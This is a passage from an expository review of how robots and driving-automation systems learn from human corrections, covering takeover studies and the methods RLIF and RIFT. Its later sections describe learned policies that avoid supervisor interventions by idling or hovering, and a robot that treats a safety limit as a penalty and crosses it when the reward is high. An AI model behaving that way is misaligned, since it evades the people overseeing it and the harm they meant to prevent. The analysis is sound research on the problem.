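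Timing helped the system work out where a person wanted the arm to go. Combining the timing of the correction with the position and velocity of the person's first grasp gave a better estimate of the goal than either alone, except when the data included the latest corrections. Once the person had released the arm, timing added nothing, because people usually let go very close to the right hole.

### Two measures of progress

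The two studies seem to disagree. Recent progress was the best predictor in the Q-OIL data, but Wang and colleagues' predictions improved when they removed the distance-to-goal feature, which they call "task progress".

The studies use the same word for different measurements. Distance to goal describes one instant, so it is the same for an arm about to reach the hole from ten centimetres away and an arm that has hovered at that distance for five seconds. Q-OIL's measure distinguishes these cases because it compares the present with a moment nine steps earlier.

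Wang and colleagues do have a feature that is closer to progress in this sense. If the arm is at position $x$ and moving with velocity $v$, its distance from goal $g$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert x-g\rVert = -\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the arm's movement and the direction of the goal. The directness feature is $\cos\theta$. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second gains 10 centimetres on the goal each second when $\cos\theta = 1$, gains nothing when it is 0 and loses 10 when it is −1. Removing directness made predictions worse at two of the four cut-offs, which agrees with the Q-OIL result.

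People may also still consider distance even if a network predicts better without it. The other features may already carry the same information, and adding distance can make the network overfit the training data. The robots also failed in different ways. Wang and colleagues' arm followed a planned path, often to the wrong place, while the robots in the Q-OIL study were still learning and could get stuck or lose progress.

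Neither analysis isolates physical danger. In the Q-OIL study, $V^*$ measures only task success, so a takeover to stop the arm from hitting the table would appear in the data as an ordinary setback at most. None of Wang and colleagues' seven features measures how close the robot is to causing harm, and their planned failures only put shapes in the wrong place. The studies therefore can't show how often safety limits cause corrections, even among their own participants.

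### Unintended commands

A rescue is deliberate, but some of what a system records as a correction is noise. A person may issue a command they didn't intend, react late, or make the right movement imprecisely, and each of these errors distorts the record differently.

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, by Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, separates what a person meant from what the interface measured. It studies a sip-and-puff device, which people with severe motor impairments can use to control a machine through hard and soft sips and puffs on a tube. A command can go wrong because the person misremembers which breath produces which action, or because they intend a soft puff and the device registers a hard one.

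Let $a$ be the action that the person wants, $\phi_i$ the breath they intend and $\phi_m$ the breath that the device measures. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid \phi_m) \propto p(a)\sum_{\phi_i} p(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)\,p(\phi_i \mid a).$$

The researchers estimated the last two probabilities separately for each user. They showed the user an action and asked which breath would produce it, then named a breath and recorded what the device measured. Because the prompt set what the user was trying to do, any mismatch was an error.

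Ten people then used the device to steer a simulated robot through 360 trials. When the system inferred with high confidence that a command was unintended, it either blocked the command or replaced it with the one it inferred the person meant. Replacing commands led to more successful trials and a lower reported workload. Blocking them made trials longer on average than giving no help, probably because people kept repeating the wrong command.

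This kind of inference depends heavily on $p(a)$, which describes what the person is likely to want. Gopinath and colleagues' participants followed a path that the system was given, so it could predict the right command fairly well at each moment. A supervisor's stop is harder to judge because the system had not predicted that one would be needed. Suppose a supervisor has a reason to stop the robot in one minute out of 1,000 and presses the button by accident in one minute out of 500. A press is then twice as likely to be a slip as a real stop, and a system that discarded presses as probable slips would discard the real stops too.

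The interface also affects the noise. In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues restricted a joystick and a head-operated controller to the kinds of commands a sip-and-puff device allows. Performance with both became worse and more like performance with the sip-and-puff device. An error rate measured on one interface may therefore not apply when the same person uses another.

### Reaction delay

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) divides a reaction into perceiving the movement, deciding whether the arm will hit something and moving in response. Perception typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

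Outside the laboratory, reactions can take far longer. *Signal or 'Noise'* found an average of 18.81 seconds between a robot's error and a person's reaction, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. Slow perception and movement can't explain a delay that long. Some people may not have noticed the error, and others may have been waiting to see what would happen. People can also react early. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five participants reacted on average 0.02 seconds before the moment the researchers had marked as the start of the error.

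Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, list distraction, errors that become visible only as they build up, and deliberate waiting as causes of late takeovers. They call all three delay, but deliberate waiting isn't noise in the sense used here because, unlike distraction, it reflects a judgement about the task. For example, a supervisor may give the robot ten seconds to get past a trolley.

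Delay makes a learning system attribute a mistake to the wrong state. Suppose a robot takes a wrong turn towards a stairwell, and its supervisor presses stop 1.5 seconds later. At ten recorded steps per second, the mistake is 15 steps before the stop. A method that marks only the last step as bad will mark driving straight ahead, which was harmless in itself. If the supervisor takes over instead of pressing stop, a method that imitates the takeover will get no example of the correct turn.

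Delay also shifts the estimated safety limit. In the earlier braking example, the supervisor meant to intervene 1.3 metres from the edge at 1 m/s and 4.3 metres from it at 2 m/s. With a delay of half a second, the recorded distances would be 0.8 and 3.3 metres. A system that ignored the delay would place the supervisor's limit too close to the edge, by 0.5 metres at the lower speed and 1 metre at the higher.

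Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning allows for reaction time by marking states as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the person hands back control, as *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The right length for this window depends on how long the person takes to react. If it is too short, it leaves out the mistake, and if it is too long, it includes harmless steps. When Zhu and colleagues marked all 30 steps before each takeover as bad, the resulting policy performed poorly.

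Their own method compares stretches of driving. After a takeover, the person rates how late it was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. The system then learns a cost for each action, so that a stretch leading to a takeover has a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided the person was at least as tolerant during the first stretch as during the second. In the stairwell example, the stretch before the stop contains both the wrong turn and some straight driving. Straight driving also appears in many stretches that nobody interrupted, so the system learns from the comparisons to assign the cost to the turn.

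On a simulated motorway with human supervision, the trained car crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning. Part of the advantage came from extra unsupervised drives. When these were left out, the figure rose to 50%. At a simulated intersection, the difference from HG-DAgger was only five percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of delay by having a computer program supervise a simulated humanoid. They trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of corrections that differed in how late the program intervened. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones, and runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. The program intervened when accumulated error exceeded a set tolerance, not after a set number of seconds, so the experiment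 represents a patient or inattentive supervisor better than one with slow reflexes.

### Consistent error is not noise

Imprecise movement is easier to deal with if the errors vary from one correction to the next. Suppose a person guides a gripper to the right place on average but misses by 2 centimetres in a random direction along a line. The average of 16 corrections will typically be off by only half a centimetre. If the person always releases the gripper 2 centimetres too far to the left, the average will remain 2 centimetres off however many corrections the system collects. With a consistent error $m$ and random scatter $\sigma$, the expected squared error of an average over $N$ independent corrections is

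$$m^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

More data shrinks only the second term. The first is a habit of correcting, and the system has to measure it to remove it.

Schrum and colleagues provide evidence that people's errors contain such a habit. Their network improved people's steering corrections on a drive it had not trained on, which would have been impossible if the errors had been pure noise. A preliminary test used artificial drivers, each of which consistently steered too much or too little and sometimes too early or too late. The network improved their corrections by 55% on new tasks.

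The same distinction applies to delay. If a supervisor is always half a second late, a system can measure the delay with timed prompts and shift each recorded stop back by half a second. If the delay varies between a tenth of a second and two seconds, the system can correct for the average but can't tell exactly where the supervisor intended any particular stop.

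## Why drivers take over from driving automation

In most of the experiments described so far, participants were told what to correct, so the results can't show how often each cause leads to corrections when nobody gives instructions. Driving data comes closer to showing this because ordinary drivers use automation on public roads every day and decide for themselves when to take over, and the car can record when they do.

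Most driving automation systems assist a driver who remains responsible for the car. Level 1 systems control either speed or steering, and Level 2 systems control both. Engineers call the switch back to manual driving a disengagement. Sometimes the system switches itself off, but usually the driver takes over by braking, steering or pressing a button.

### A week of commuting

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence about drivers' reasons in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*. They recruited participants within Porsche and lent each a test car for a week of commuting. The driver steered, and the assistance system controlled only the car's speed. It kept to the speed limit, slowed for bends and roundabouts, and followed the vehicle ahead at a distance.

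The researchers asked participants to use the system as much as possible but to override it whenever they felt the need. After each correction, the driver recorded a voice note describing the situation, what they had done, why, and what they had wanted the car to do. Usable data from 17 of the 26 participants covered 165 drives, 4,334 km and 3,335 corrections, or one every 1.7 minutes. The shares below weight each driver equally so people with long commutes don't dominate the results.

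| Reason for the correction | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic the system was not built to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong sensor or map data | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Unknown | 2.3% |
| Other | 1.4% |

Many of the preferences were for going faster. About a quarter of all corrections changed the speed on a straight road, and 85% of these increased it, usually by raising the set speed to slightly above the legal limit. These increases are unlikely to reflect a safety limit.

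However, the classification has no category for safety. It sorts corrections by what the system got wrong or couldn't do, so those made for safety could appear under several headings. Braking at give-way points and red lights accounts for 72% of the traffic category, or about a fifth of all corrections. The system reacts only to the vehicle ahead, so without the driver it would have carried on into the junction. Another 3% of corrections were for vehicles ahead that the system hadn't detected. Even the preference category includes corrections that slowed the car, for instance before a turn, and these make up roughly 8% of all corrections. A driver who brakes before a turn may dislike the sideways pull or fear leaving the road, and in either case would probably describe the car as too fast.

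If all of these corrections came from safety limits, the share would be about 30%, not counting smaller groups such as responses to cars cutting in. If drivers stopped at red lights only to obey the law and slowed for turns only for comfort, the share could be close to zero, and the data can't narrow this range much further.

The choice of participants probably raised the share of takeovers that reflected preferences. Schwager and colleagues wanted people who already knew the system and their route, because pre-tests showed that newcomers used the system more cautiously. They also favoured rural commutes. The system didn't steer, so it couldn't prompt a takeover by drifting out of its lane.

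The 53.7% figure also includes corrections that are not takeovers, such as when a driver changes the set speed with a lever and the system stays in control. Such changes on straight roads make up nearly a fifth of all corrections, and excluding them lowers the share of preferences to roughly 45%.

Habits are harder to find in these data. Six of the 17 drivers made over 80% of the corrections that delayed braking for a lower speed limit, and two never raised the set speed above the legal limit. Stable differences like these could reflect preferences or habits, and some may reflect different routes. People who are asked for a reason also tend to give one, even if they acted out of habit.

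The estimate for slips is more useful because it is a rate for ordinary use. Drivers made 77 unintentional corrections in 92.8 hours, or about one every 72 minutes, not counting any slips they didn't notice or report.

All 17 participants agreed that they would be more satisfied if they needed to correct the car less, and those who corrected it more often per minute were less satisfied with it (correlation −0.60). For corrections in traffic that the system wasn't built to handle, the correlation was weaker (−0.32) and not statistically significant. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for failing at tasks it wasn't designed for. That would fit the evidence that people judge robots against their expectations, but with only 17 drivers, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

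### Reasons given in interviews

Cars that also steer give drivers more to worry about. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot about whether and why they disengaged their driving automation. Most of them also had FSD Beta, an early version of Tesla's Level 2 system for ordinary streets.

Some drivers took over because they anticipated a failure or saw the car steer towards other traffic. Others were in a hurry, wanted to enjoy driving, or found the car's behaviour unnatural. A few disengaged the system accidentally by applying too much force to the steering wheel. One turned it off near a woman and her dog because the car might turn clumsily and look embarrassing, not because it was likely to hit them. Several turned it off when they were tired, since supervising it took more attention than they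 had to spare, and a recording of the road would not show that reason.

Some of the drivers who described dangerous situations weren't sure that the car would have failed. One wondered whether the car would accelerate properly when turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic, and said, "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out." Another feared a head-on collision at 40 miles per hour and took over despite believing that the car would have corrected itself. A third took over in corners because the car didn't drive the way they did, although it could probably have managed the corners safely. The first two drivers seem to have been enforcing a safety limit, while the third had a preference about driving style.

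The interviews show the variety of reasons but not how common each one is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the participants were men. Participants recalled their general behaviour rather than explaining a particular takeover. Nordhoff and De Winter also counted leaving the system switched off as a form of disengagement.

### Judging takeovers from recordings

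Researchers can also judge from recordings whether a situation was dangerous. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", meaning challenging ones that could in principle have led to a crash. If each belongs to a different disengagement, that is 46% of the total. The annotators judged that the driver had acted in time in all 8,729.

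Most of these drivers apparently acted before there was an emergency. According to Rei's summary in *MIT Study*, posted on the technology site Slashdot, 90.6% of the responses were anticipatory and only 4.5% were rapid reactions. Rei gives a slightly different total of 8,682 situations, which would mean about 390 rapid reactions, or 2% of the disengagements examined. A commenter who claimed to have taken part wrote that Autopilot handled the crests of hills badly, and that this explained many of their takeovers. If a driver takes over before the crest, the recording shows the car going over the hill normally, without the problem the driver anticipated.

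*MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, an article in The Drive, objects that these drivers were probably not typical. Some were Tesla owners recruited partly through fan forums, who may have wanted Autopilot to look safe. Others drove MIT's cars after the researchers had checked their records and trained them. Either group might have taken over earlier than most people would, which would inflate the share of anticipatory responses. What counted as tricky or timely was also a matter of judgement.

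Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) avoided that judgement in *Takeover Context Matters* by sorting 739 takeovers by how the car moved. The takeovers came from the same MIT driving programme and were made by eight drivers using Autopilot and eight using Cadillac's Super Cruise. A clustering algorithm grouped the takeovers by speed, braking, acceleration and steering in the ten seconds after the disengagement.

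In 467 of the 739 takeovers (63%), the driver barely braked or steered. About 40% of these gentle takeovers came within a minute of the car reaching a slip road or a smaller road, so many drivers were probably preparing to leave the highway. Only 46 takeovers (6%) fell into the groups with large steering movements, and these mostly happened in slow traffic. But a driver who takes over gently may still have a safety motive. Someone who takes over 200 metres before roadworks may brake and steer no more than someone who takes over 200 metres before an exit.

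### Sixteen thousand takeovers

A much larger collection shows how many takeovers accompany a manoeuvre the driver was going to make anyway. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings came from users of openpilot, software that can either drive a car or record what the car's factory-fitted system does. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the disengagement to ten seconds after.

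| What the car did around the takeover | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued in its lane or behind another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turned | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopped or slowed for a light, sign or stop line | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changed lanes, merged or left the road | 2,581 | 16% |
| Something unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

Turns, lane changes and stops account for 60% of the collection. In many of these cases, the driver presumably took over for a maneuver that the system couldn't perform or had no indication that the driver wanted. A planned turn, like the rescue of a stuck robot, fits none of the four original causes. The car may have been driving well until the driver needed to turn. Stops are more ambiguous, because a driver who brakes for a red light may also be preventing a crash. The labels are also imperfect. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original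 labels, their labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

Wang and Zhou also examined a "safety-critical" subset. They screened 5,781 takeovers in which the car was moving faster than 3 m/s, and reviewed 749 (13%) that met at least one of nine criteria. The criteria included braking harder than 5 m/s², being on course to cross a lane line within one second, and having a time to collision below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

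The 13% figure depends heavily on the criteria. Four of them select the most extreme 2% of takeovers on some measure, such as how fast the steering wheel turned, so they would select about the same number if everyone drove twice as gently. Eight of the nine also use only data from the seconds after the disengagement. A driver who brakes hard can therefore make a takeover "critical", while one who sees the same danger earlier and slows down smoothly may not meet any criterion. Wang and Zhou caution that the subset doesn't show how common such cases are in assisted driving, or what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

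In 43% of the review's 749 dangerous-looking cases, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. Sharp bends were involved in 16% and sudden cut-ins in 11%, and a case could have more than one label. The danger often kept growing after the driver took over, so measuring it only at the moment of takeover would miss the increase. In a separate set of 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, 78.5% reached a lower time to collision in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before it.

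Another analysis asked whether drivers take over when the car approaches a vehicle in a way that a human driver wouldn't. If the gap is $s$ metres and is closing at $c$ metres per second, the "looming" is

$$\Lambda = \frac{c}{s},$$

the reciprocal of the time to collision. Wang and Zhou fitted a braking model to the way people drove after takeovers. For each moment before a takeover, they then started the model from the car's state one second earlier and compared its looming, $\hat\Lambda_H$, with the looming that the automation had actually produced:

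$$D = \max(0,\ \Lambda - \hat\Lambda_H).$$

Suppose the car is 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 6 m/s, so the looming is 0.20 per second. If the model would have braked slightly, the car would now be closing at 5.7 m/s with about the same gap, and the looming would be 0.19 per second. The excess, $D$, is therefore 0.01 per second. Across 1,887 approaches with 308 disengagements, an excess of this size was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement over the next quarter of a second.

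The calculation already controlled for closing speed and looming, so the result suggests that people respond to how the car drives as well as to how close it is. But adding the excess improved the predictions only slightly, raising the chance that the model ranked a moment of disengagement above a moment without one from 75.6% to 76.5%. The result also doesn't distinguish fear from discomfort, because late braking can cause either and both would produce the same association.

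### Official disengagement reports

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report and explain disengagements every year. These reports may be a useful source of reasons for takeovers, because the test drivers are trained and the companies can inspect the car's logs.

The explanations in disengagement reports are usually too vague to use. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, written for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements, some of them "out of an abundance of caution". Only 4% of the reports gave a distinct description of what had happened. They also review an earlier study that excluded about 147,000 of nearly 160,000 disengagements because two companies had described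 every human-initiated one as "operator takeover".

The better descriptions mostly concern faults in the car. Khan and colleagues attribute 24% of the disengagements with known causes to prediction errors, such as misjudging where another road user was going, and 21% to planning. A car that wrongly expects a cyclist to stop may drive into the cyclist's path, while one that wrongly expects the cyclist to pull out may brake unnecessarily and annoy the person supervising it. If the supervisor took over in either case, the recorded cause would be the same, but only the first takeover would suggest a safety limit.

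### Replaying a takeover

Simulation can address what the car would have done if nobody had intervened, a question that reports and recordings leave open. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, replayed disengagements from its test cars around Phoenix, Arizona, in simulation.

A replay starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over. Waymo runs the same version of the driving software on the recorded sensor data and simulates the next few seconds. It then checks whether the simulated car would overlap with the recorded position of anyone else on the road.

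An overlap in the replay doesn't always mean the vehicles would have collided, because other people might have behaved differently. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up, so the driver behind doesn't need to brake. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the recorded path of the car behind runs into it. Waymo therefore replaces that path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions, which includes a reaction time and limits on braking and steering. If the vehicles still touch, Waymo counts the replay as a simulated contact.

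The data cover 6.1 million miles, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained operator on board. They include 47 contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Eighteen happened on the road, and 29 happened in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not taken over. In 27 of the simulated cases, the takeover had prevented any real contact. In the other two, a real collision followed the takeover, but the simulated one was worse.

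Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, and that only a "tiny fraction" are for reasons related to safety. If the 99.9% figure refers to the same miles, there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements.

The few prevented contacts could still have been serious. Five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag inflated or would have been expected to, were simulated. In one, another driver was travelling the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car brakes to a stop and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour. This assumes that the other driver, who seemed badly impaired or exhausted, would have kept going.

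Such assumptions can also cause the simulation to miss contacts. Waymo models how other people would respond only when the first check finds an overlap. Suppose an operator brakes to let another car merge, and the other driver accelerates through the space. The check may find no overlap between that car's recorded path and the simulated Waymo car, even though the other driver might have hesitated and been hit if the operator hadn't braked. Schwall and colleagues also note that their model produces a single response where real people's responses would vary, and that later models might give different results.

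### Why a harmless replay doesn't rule out a safety limit

Estimates of how often takeovers involve danger range from less than 0.1% in Waymo's replays to 13% in Wang and Zhou's screened takeovers and 46% in the MIT annotations. The studies differed in their cars and drivers, and also in what they measured. The MIT annotators judged the situation, Wang and Zhou mostly measured the car's movement after the takeover, and Waymo predicted whether there would have been contact. None of them measured the limit that the driver was trying to enforce.

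Waymo's result is the easiest to misread. As in the stairwell example, a takeover can come from a safety limit even when a replay without contact suggests it was unnecessary, because the driver has to act before knowing the outcome.

Suppose an operator refuses to accept more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision, and takes over as soon as the risk reaches that level. If $p_i$ is the risk at takeover $i$, the expected share of $n$ takeovers that would have ended in a collision is the average risk,

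$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \approx \frac{1}{2000} = 0.05\%.$$

Even if every one of these takeovers enforced a safety limit and the operator judged the risk perfectly, a perfect replay would still find no collision in 99.95% of them. The figure could be the same if operators took over mainly for routine reasons and only occasionally because of danger. Schwall and colleagues may be right that few disengagements are for safety, but the replays are compatible with both explanations, so the evidence has to come from the operators' reasons.

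Most drivers are less well informed than this operator. They tend to leave a margin, and they have to guess what the car is about to do. For example, suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. It can stop in 30 metres and will start braking by itself when it is 40 metres away. The driver would need 45 metres, because the car travels 15 metres in the three-quarters of a second it takes to move a foot to the brake. At 50 metres the car still hasn't slowed, so the driver brakes. A replay without the driver's intervention would show the car stopping with 10 metres to spare. But if the driver had waited to see whether the car would brake, and it hadn't, it would have been too late to avoid the lorry.

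A safety limit may also cover more than physical contact. If a car would have passed a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare, the replay would show no contact, though many drivers would consider that pass unacceptable whatever the benefit. Waymo doesn't rely on outcomes alone either. It looks for minor events that could have had more serious consequences in different circumstances, as Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*.

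A takeover that prevents a contact is not necessarily made for safety, either. Four of Waymo's simulated contacts involved another driver trying to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. The replays indicate that the operators' takeovers prevented these contacts, but the replays would look the same if an operator had taken over because the turn was too slow and had never noticed the other car.

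## When a safety limit is learned as a goal or a preference

People can rarely tell from driving records whether a safety limit caused a takeover. Even when one did, a system that learns from the takeover may not learn the limit. It may learn avoiding interventions as its only goal, which a delivery robot could achieve by never leaving its dock. Or it may learn that crossing the limit carries a penalty, and cross it when the reward is high enough.

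### Avoiding interventions as the whole goal

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, has no task reward, only its penalty of −1 for the step before each intervention. If the penalized steps come at times $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the total is

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{t_i},$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and discounts the future. The best possible total is zero, and every policy that never provokes an intervention achieves it. A robot that delivers all its parcels by the long corridor scores zero, and so does the one in the dock.

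This did little harm in Luo and colleagues' main simulations, where RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best variant of DAgger, and its advantage grew when the expert's own actions were poor. The harm was small because the simulated expert usually intervened when its own action was better than the learner's by a set margin, so it corrected idling as well as danger. But a supervisor who only enforces a safety limit would not intervene to stop idling.

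Pronovost and colleagues work out what a system can learn from interventions alone. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor intervenes on action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state. The policy's intervention rate is the sum of $d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The possible values of $d^\pi$ form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. The rate changes linearly across this solid, so it is lowest on one of the solid's faces, which may be a single corner or a large flat side. Interventions can be used to train the system to reach that face, but they don't determine which point on it the system should choose.

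How much this matters depends on the true reward $r^*$, which the system doesn't know. Pronovost and colleagues measure the informativeness of a supervisor's interventions by the largest gap in true reward between two policies on the face $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$:

$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \langle d - d',\, r^* \rangle.$$

Interventions are informative when the gap is small. Suppose the delivery robot earns 8 points an hour by using the long corridor and nothing by staying in its dock. If the supervisor stops it only at the stairwell, both policies are on the face and the gap is at least 8. If the supervisor also intervenes whenever the robot idles, the dock policy is no longer on the face. So a supervisor who enforces only a safety limit gives uninformative interventions in this sense, however accurately they judge the danger.

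Something other than the interventions has to choose among the policies that remain. RLIF's learning algorithm includes a bonus for varied behaviour, so in effect it acts as randomly as it can without provoking an intervention. Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations, and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

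The second term measures how far the new policy's choice of actions differs from the prior policy's, and $\omega$ sets its weight. The best policy under this objective never has a higher intervention rate than the prior policy, whereas a strong enough bonus for variety can raise the rate.

### A lander that stays in the air

The simulated lunar lander mentioned earlier shows the difference. Its rule stops the craft only for descending too fast near the ground. Pronovost and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, plotted the states it passed through, and then wrote the rule so that the expert would never break it.

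Both methods learned to avoid being stopped. RLIF did so by staying away from the ground, in different ways across runs, while RIFT landed. The stops taught RIFT only not to descend too fast, and the rest of its landing behavior came from the prior policy. When Pronovost and colleagues built a prior policy from the intervention signal alone, it landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

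Some of the rules stopped the craft because of its horizontal motion, regardless of how fast it was descending. When RIFT failed under those rules, the craft crashed into the ground. Avoiding every stop protects a system only from the dangers that the supervisor's stops covered.

An overcautious rule did less damage. When the rule also stopped descents at speeds the expert used, RIFT learned to approach more slowly than the expert or its own prior policy, and it sometimes circled back for another attempt. This is encouraging because supervisors usually leave a safety margin.

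Another set of tests used stops based on the value of each action, and then made them late or unreliable.

| Condition | RLIF landed successfully | RIFT landed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on time | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| False stops in 80% of episodes | 47% | 92% |
| False stops in 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in its column mean little. No people took part in these experiments, and every intervention came from a trained policy or a written rule. The delays were fixed and the errors were random. A supervisor who grows stricter as the robot improves, or who waits when the robot seems to be recovering, would be a harder test.

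Even without a penalty, a system can learn to avoid emergency stops at the expense of its task. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for stops to zero and treated each stop as the end of the episode, with no reward to follow. The policy should have stayed the same, but it learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, because a stop meant losing all the reward it could have received later. They fix this by recording the episode as cut short, so that the algorithm still counts the estimated value of the state in which the stop happened.

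RIFT takes the task into account, but for any fixed $\omega$ it also allows a trade-off between being stopped and departing from the prior policy. In the lander experiments, where commands run from −1 to 1, departing from the prior policy's command by half a unit carries a penalty of about 0.05 points per step, so twenty such steps are penalized as much as one stop. Only as $\omega$ approaches zero does the policy avoid stops no matter how far it must depart from the prior policy.

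### The limit as a price

Suppose the shortcut past the stairwell saves the robot 2 points compared with the long corridor, but the supervisor enforces a safety limit by stopping the robot every time it tries the shortcut. The robot's software can't represent a safety limit, so it models the supervisor as subtracting a penalty $p$ for passing the edge. It starts with every value of $p$ from 0 to 6 equally likely.

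If the supervisor never makes mistakes, a stop means that $p$ is at least 2. The estimate is then uniform between 2 and 6, with an average of 4. Further stops don't change it, because they only confirm that $p$ is at least 2.

Then an urgent parcel arrives, and the shortcut saves 5 points. The expected gain from taking the shortcut is $5 - 4 = 1$, so the robot crosses. Its arithmetic is correct, and its supervisor has been consistent.

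The decision depends on a number that no stop has tested, the largest penalty the software considers possible.

| Largest penalty considered | Average penalty after the stops | Decision when the shortcut saves 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Cross |
| 8 | 5 | Indifferent |
| 10 | 6 | Stay away |

Even in the first row, the estimate leaves a one in four chance that the penalty exceeds 5. A robot that refused to cross whenever the supervisor might well object would stay away, but one that goes by the average penalty treats that chance like any other drawback.

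If the supervisor is watching the urgent run, they will stop the robot again and the estimate will rise to between 5 and 6. But no number of stops could keep the robot away when it would save 7 points, because that exceeds every penalty the software can represent. Testing the robot with larger savings under supervision would reveal the difference between a limit and a penalty, but ordinary runs may not reveal it until a saving that large comes up.

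### Why a penalty can work in one place and fail in another

The robot's penalty isn't always wrong. On ordinary runs, where the shortcut saves 2 points, a penalty of 4 produces exactly the behaviour that the supervisor wants. Lagrange multipliers explain why. To maximize reward $R(\pi)$ while keeping some cost $C(\pi)$, such as the number of passes along the edge, no higher than $\epsilon$, one can solve

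$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ R(\pi) - \lambda\bigl(C(\pi) - \epsilon\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. If the policy violates the constraint, $\lambda$ rises until the penalty outweighs the reward gained by violating it. At the stairwell, $\epsilon$ is zero and any $\lambda$ above 2 is enough on ordinary runs. On the urgent run, $\lambda$ has to exceed 5. The supervisor's limit is the same on both runs, so the penalty needed to enforce it depends on the available rewards as well as on the supervisor. If a robot remembers the penalty but not the limit, that penalty can become too low when the rewards change.

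In some problems, no penalty on risk can replace a safety limit. Suppose the supervisor accepts a risk of up to 1 fall in 10,000 trips, and the robot can pass the stairwell at three speeds.

| Speed | Falls per 10,000 trips | Points gained | Score at price $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 | $0$ |
| Medium | 1 | 0.8 | $0.8 - \lambda$ |
| Fast | 2 | 2 | $2 - 2\lambda$ |

Medium is the best speed the supervisor would accept. It beats slow only if $\lambda$ is below 0.8, and beats fast only if $\lambda$ is above 1.2, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the robot choose it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for a smooth problem, minimizing $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a set level. The two ends of the range tie when the penalty is exactly 1, and any other penalty moves the answer to one end, where it either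 breaks the constraint or leaves $\cos x$ far higher than the constraint requires.

Randomizing would remove the gap in the table. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between slow and fast averages 1 fall in 10,000 trips and gains 1 point, which is better than medium. But at the matching penalty weight, $\lambda = 1$, slow and fast score the same, so the weight alone doesn't determine how often the robot should choose each. And a supervisor who applies the limit to every trip would reject the fast ones.

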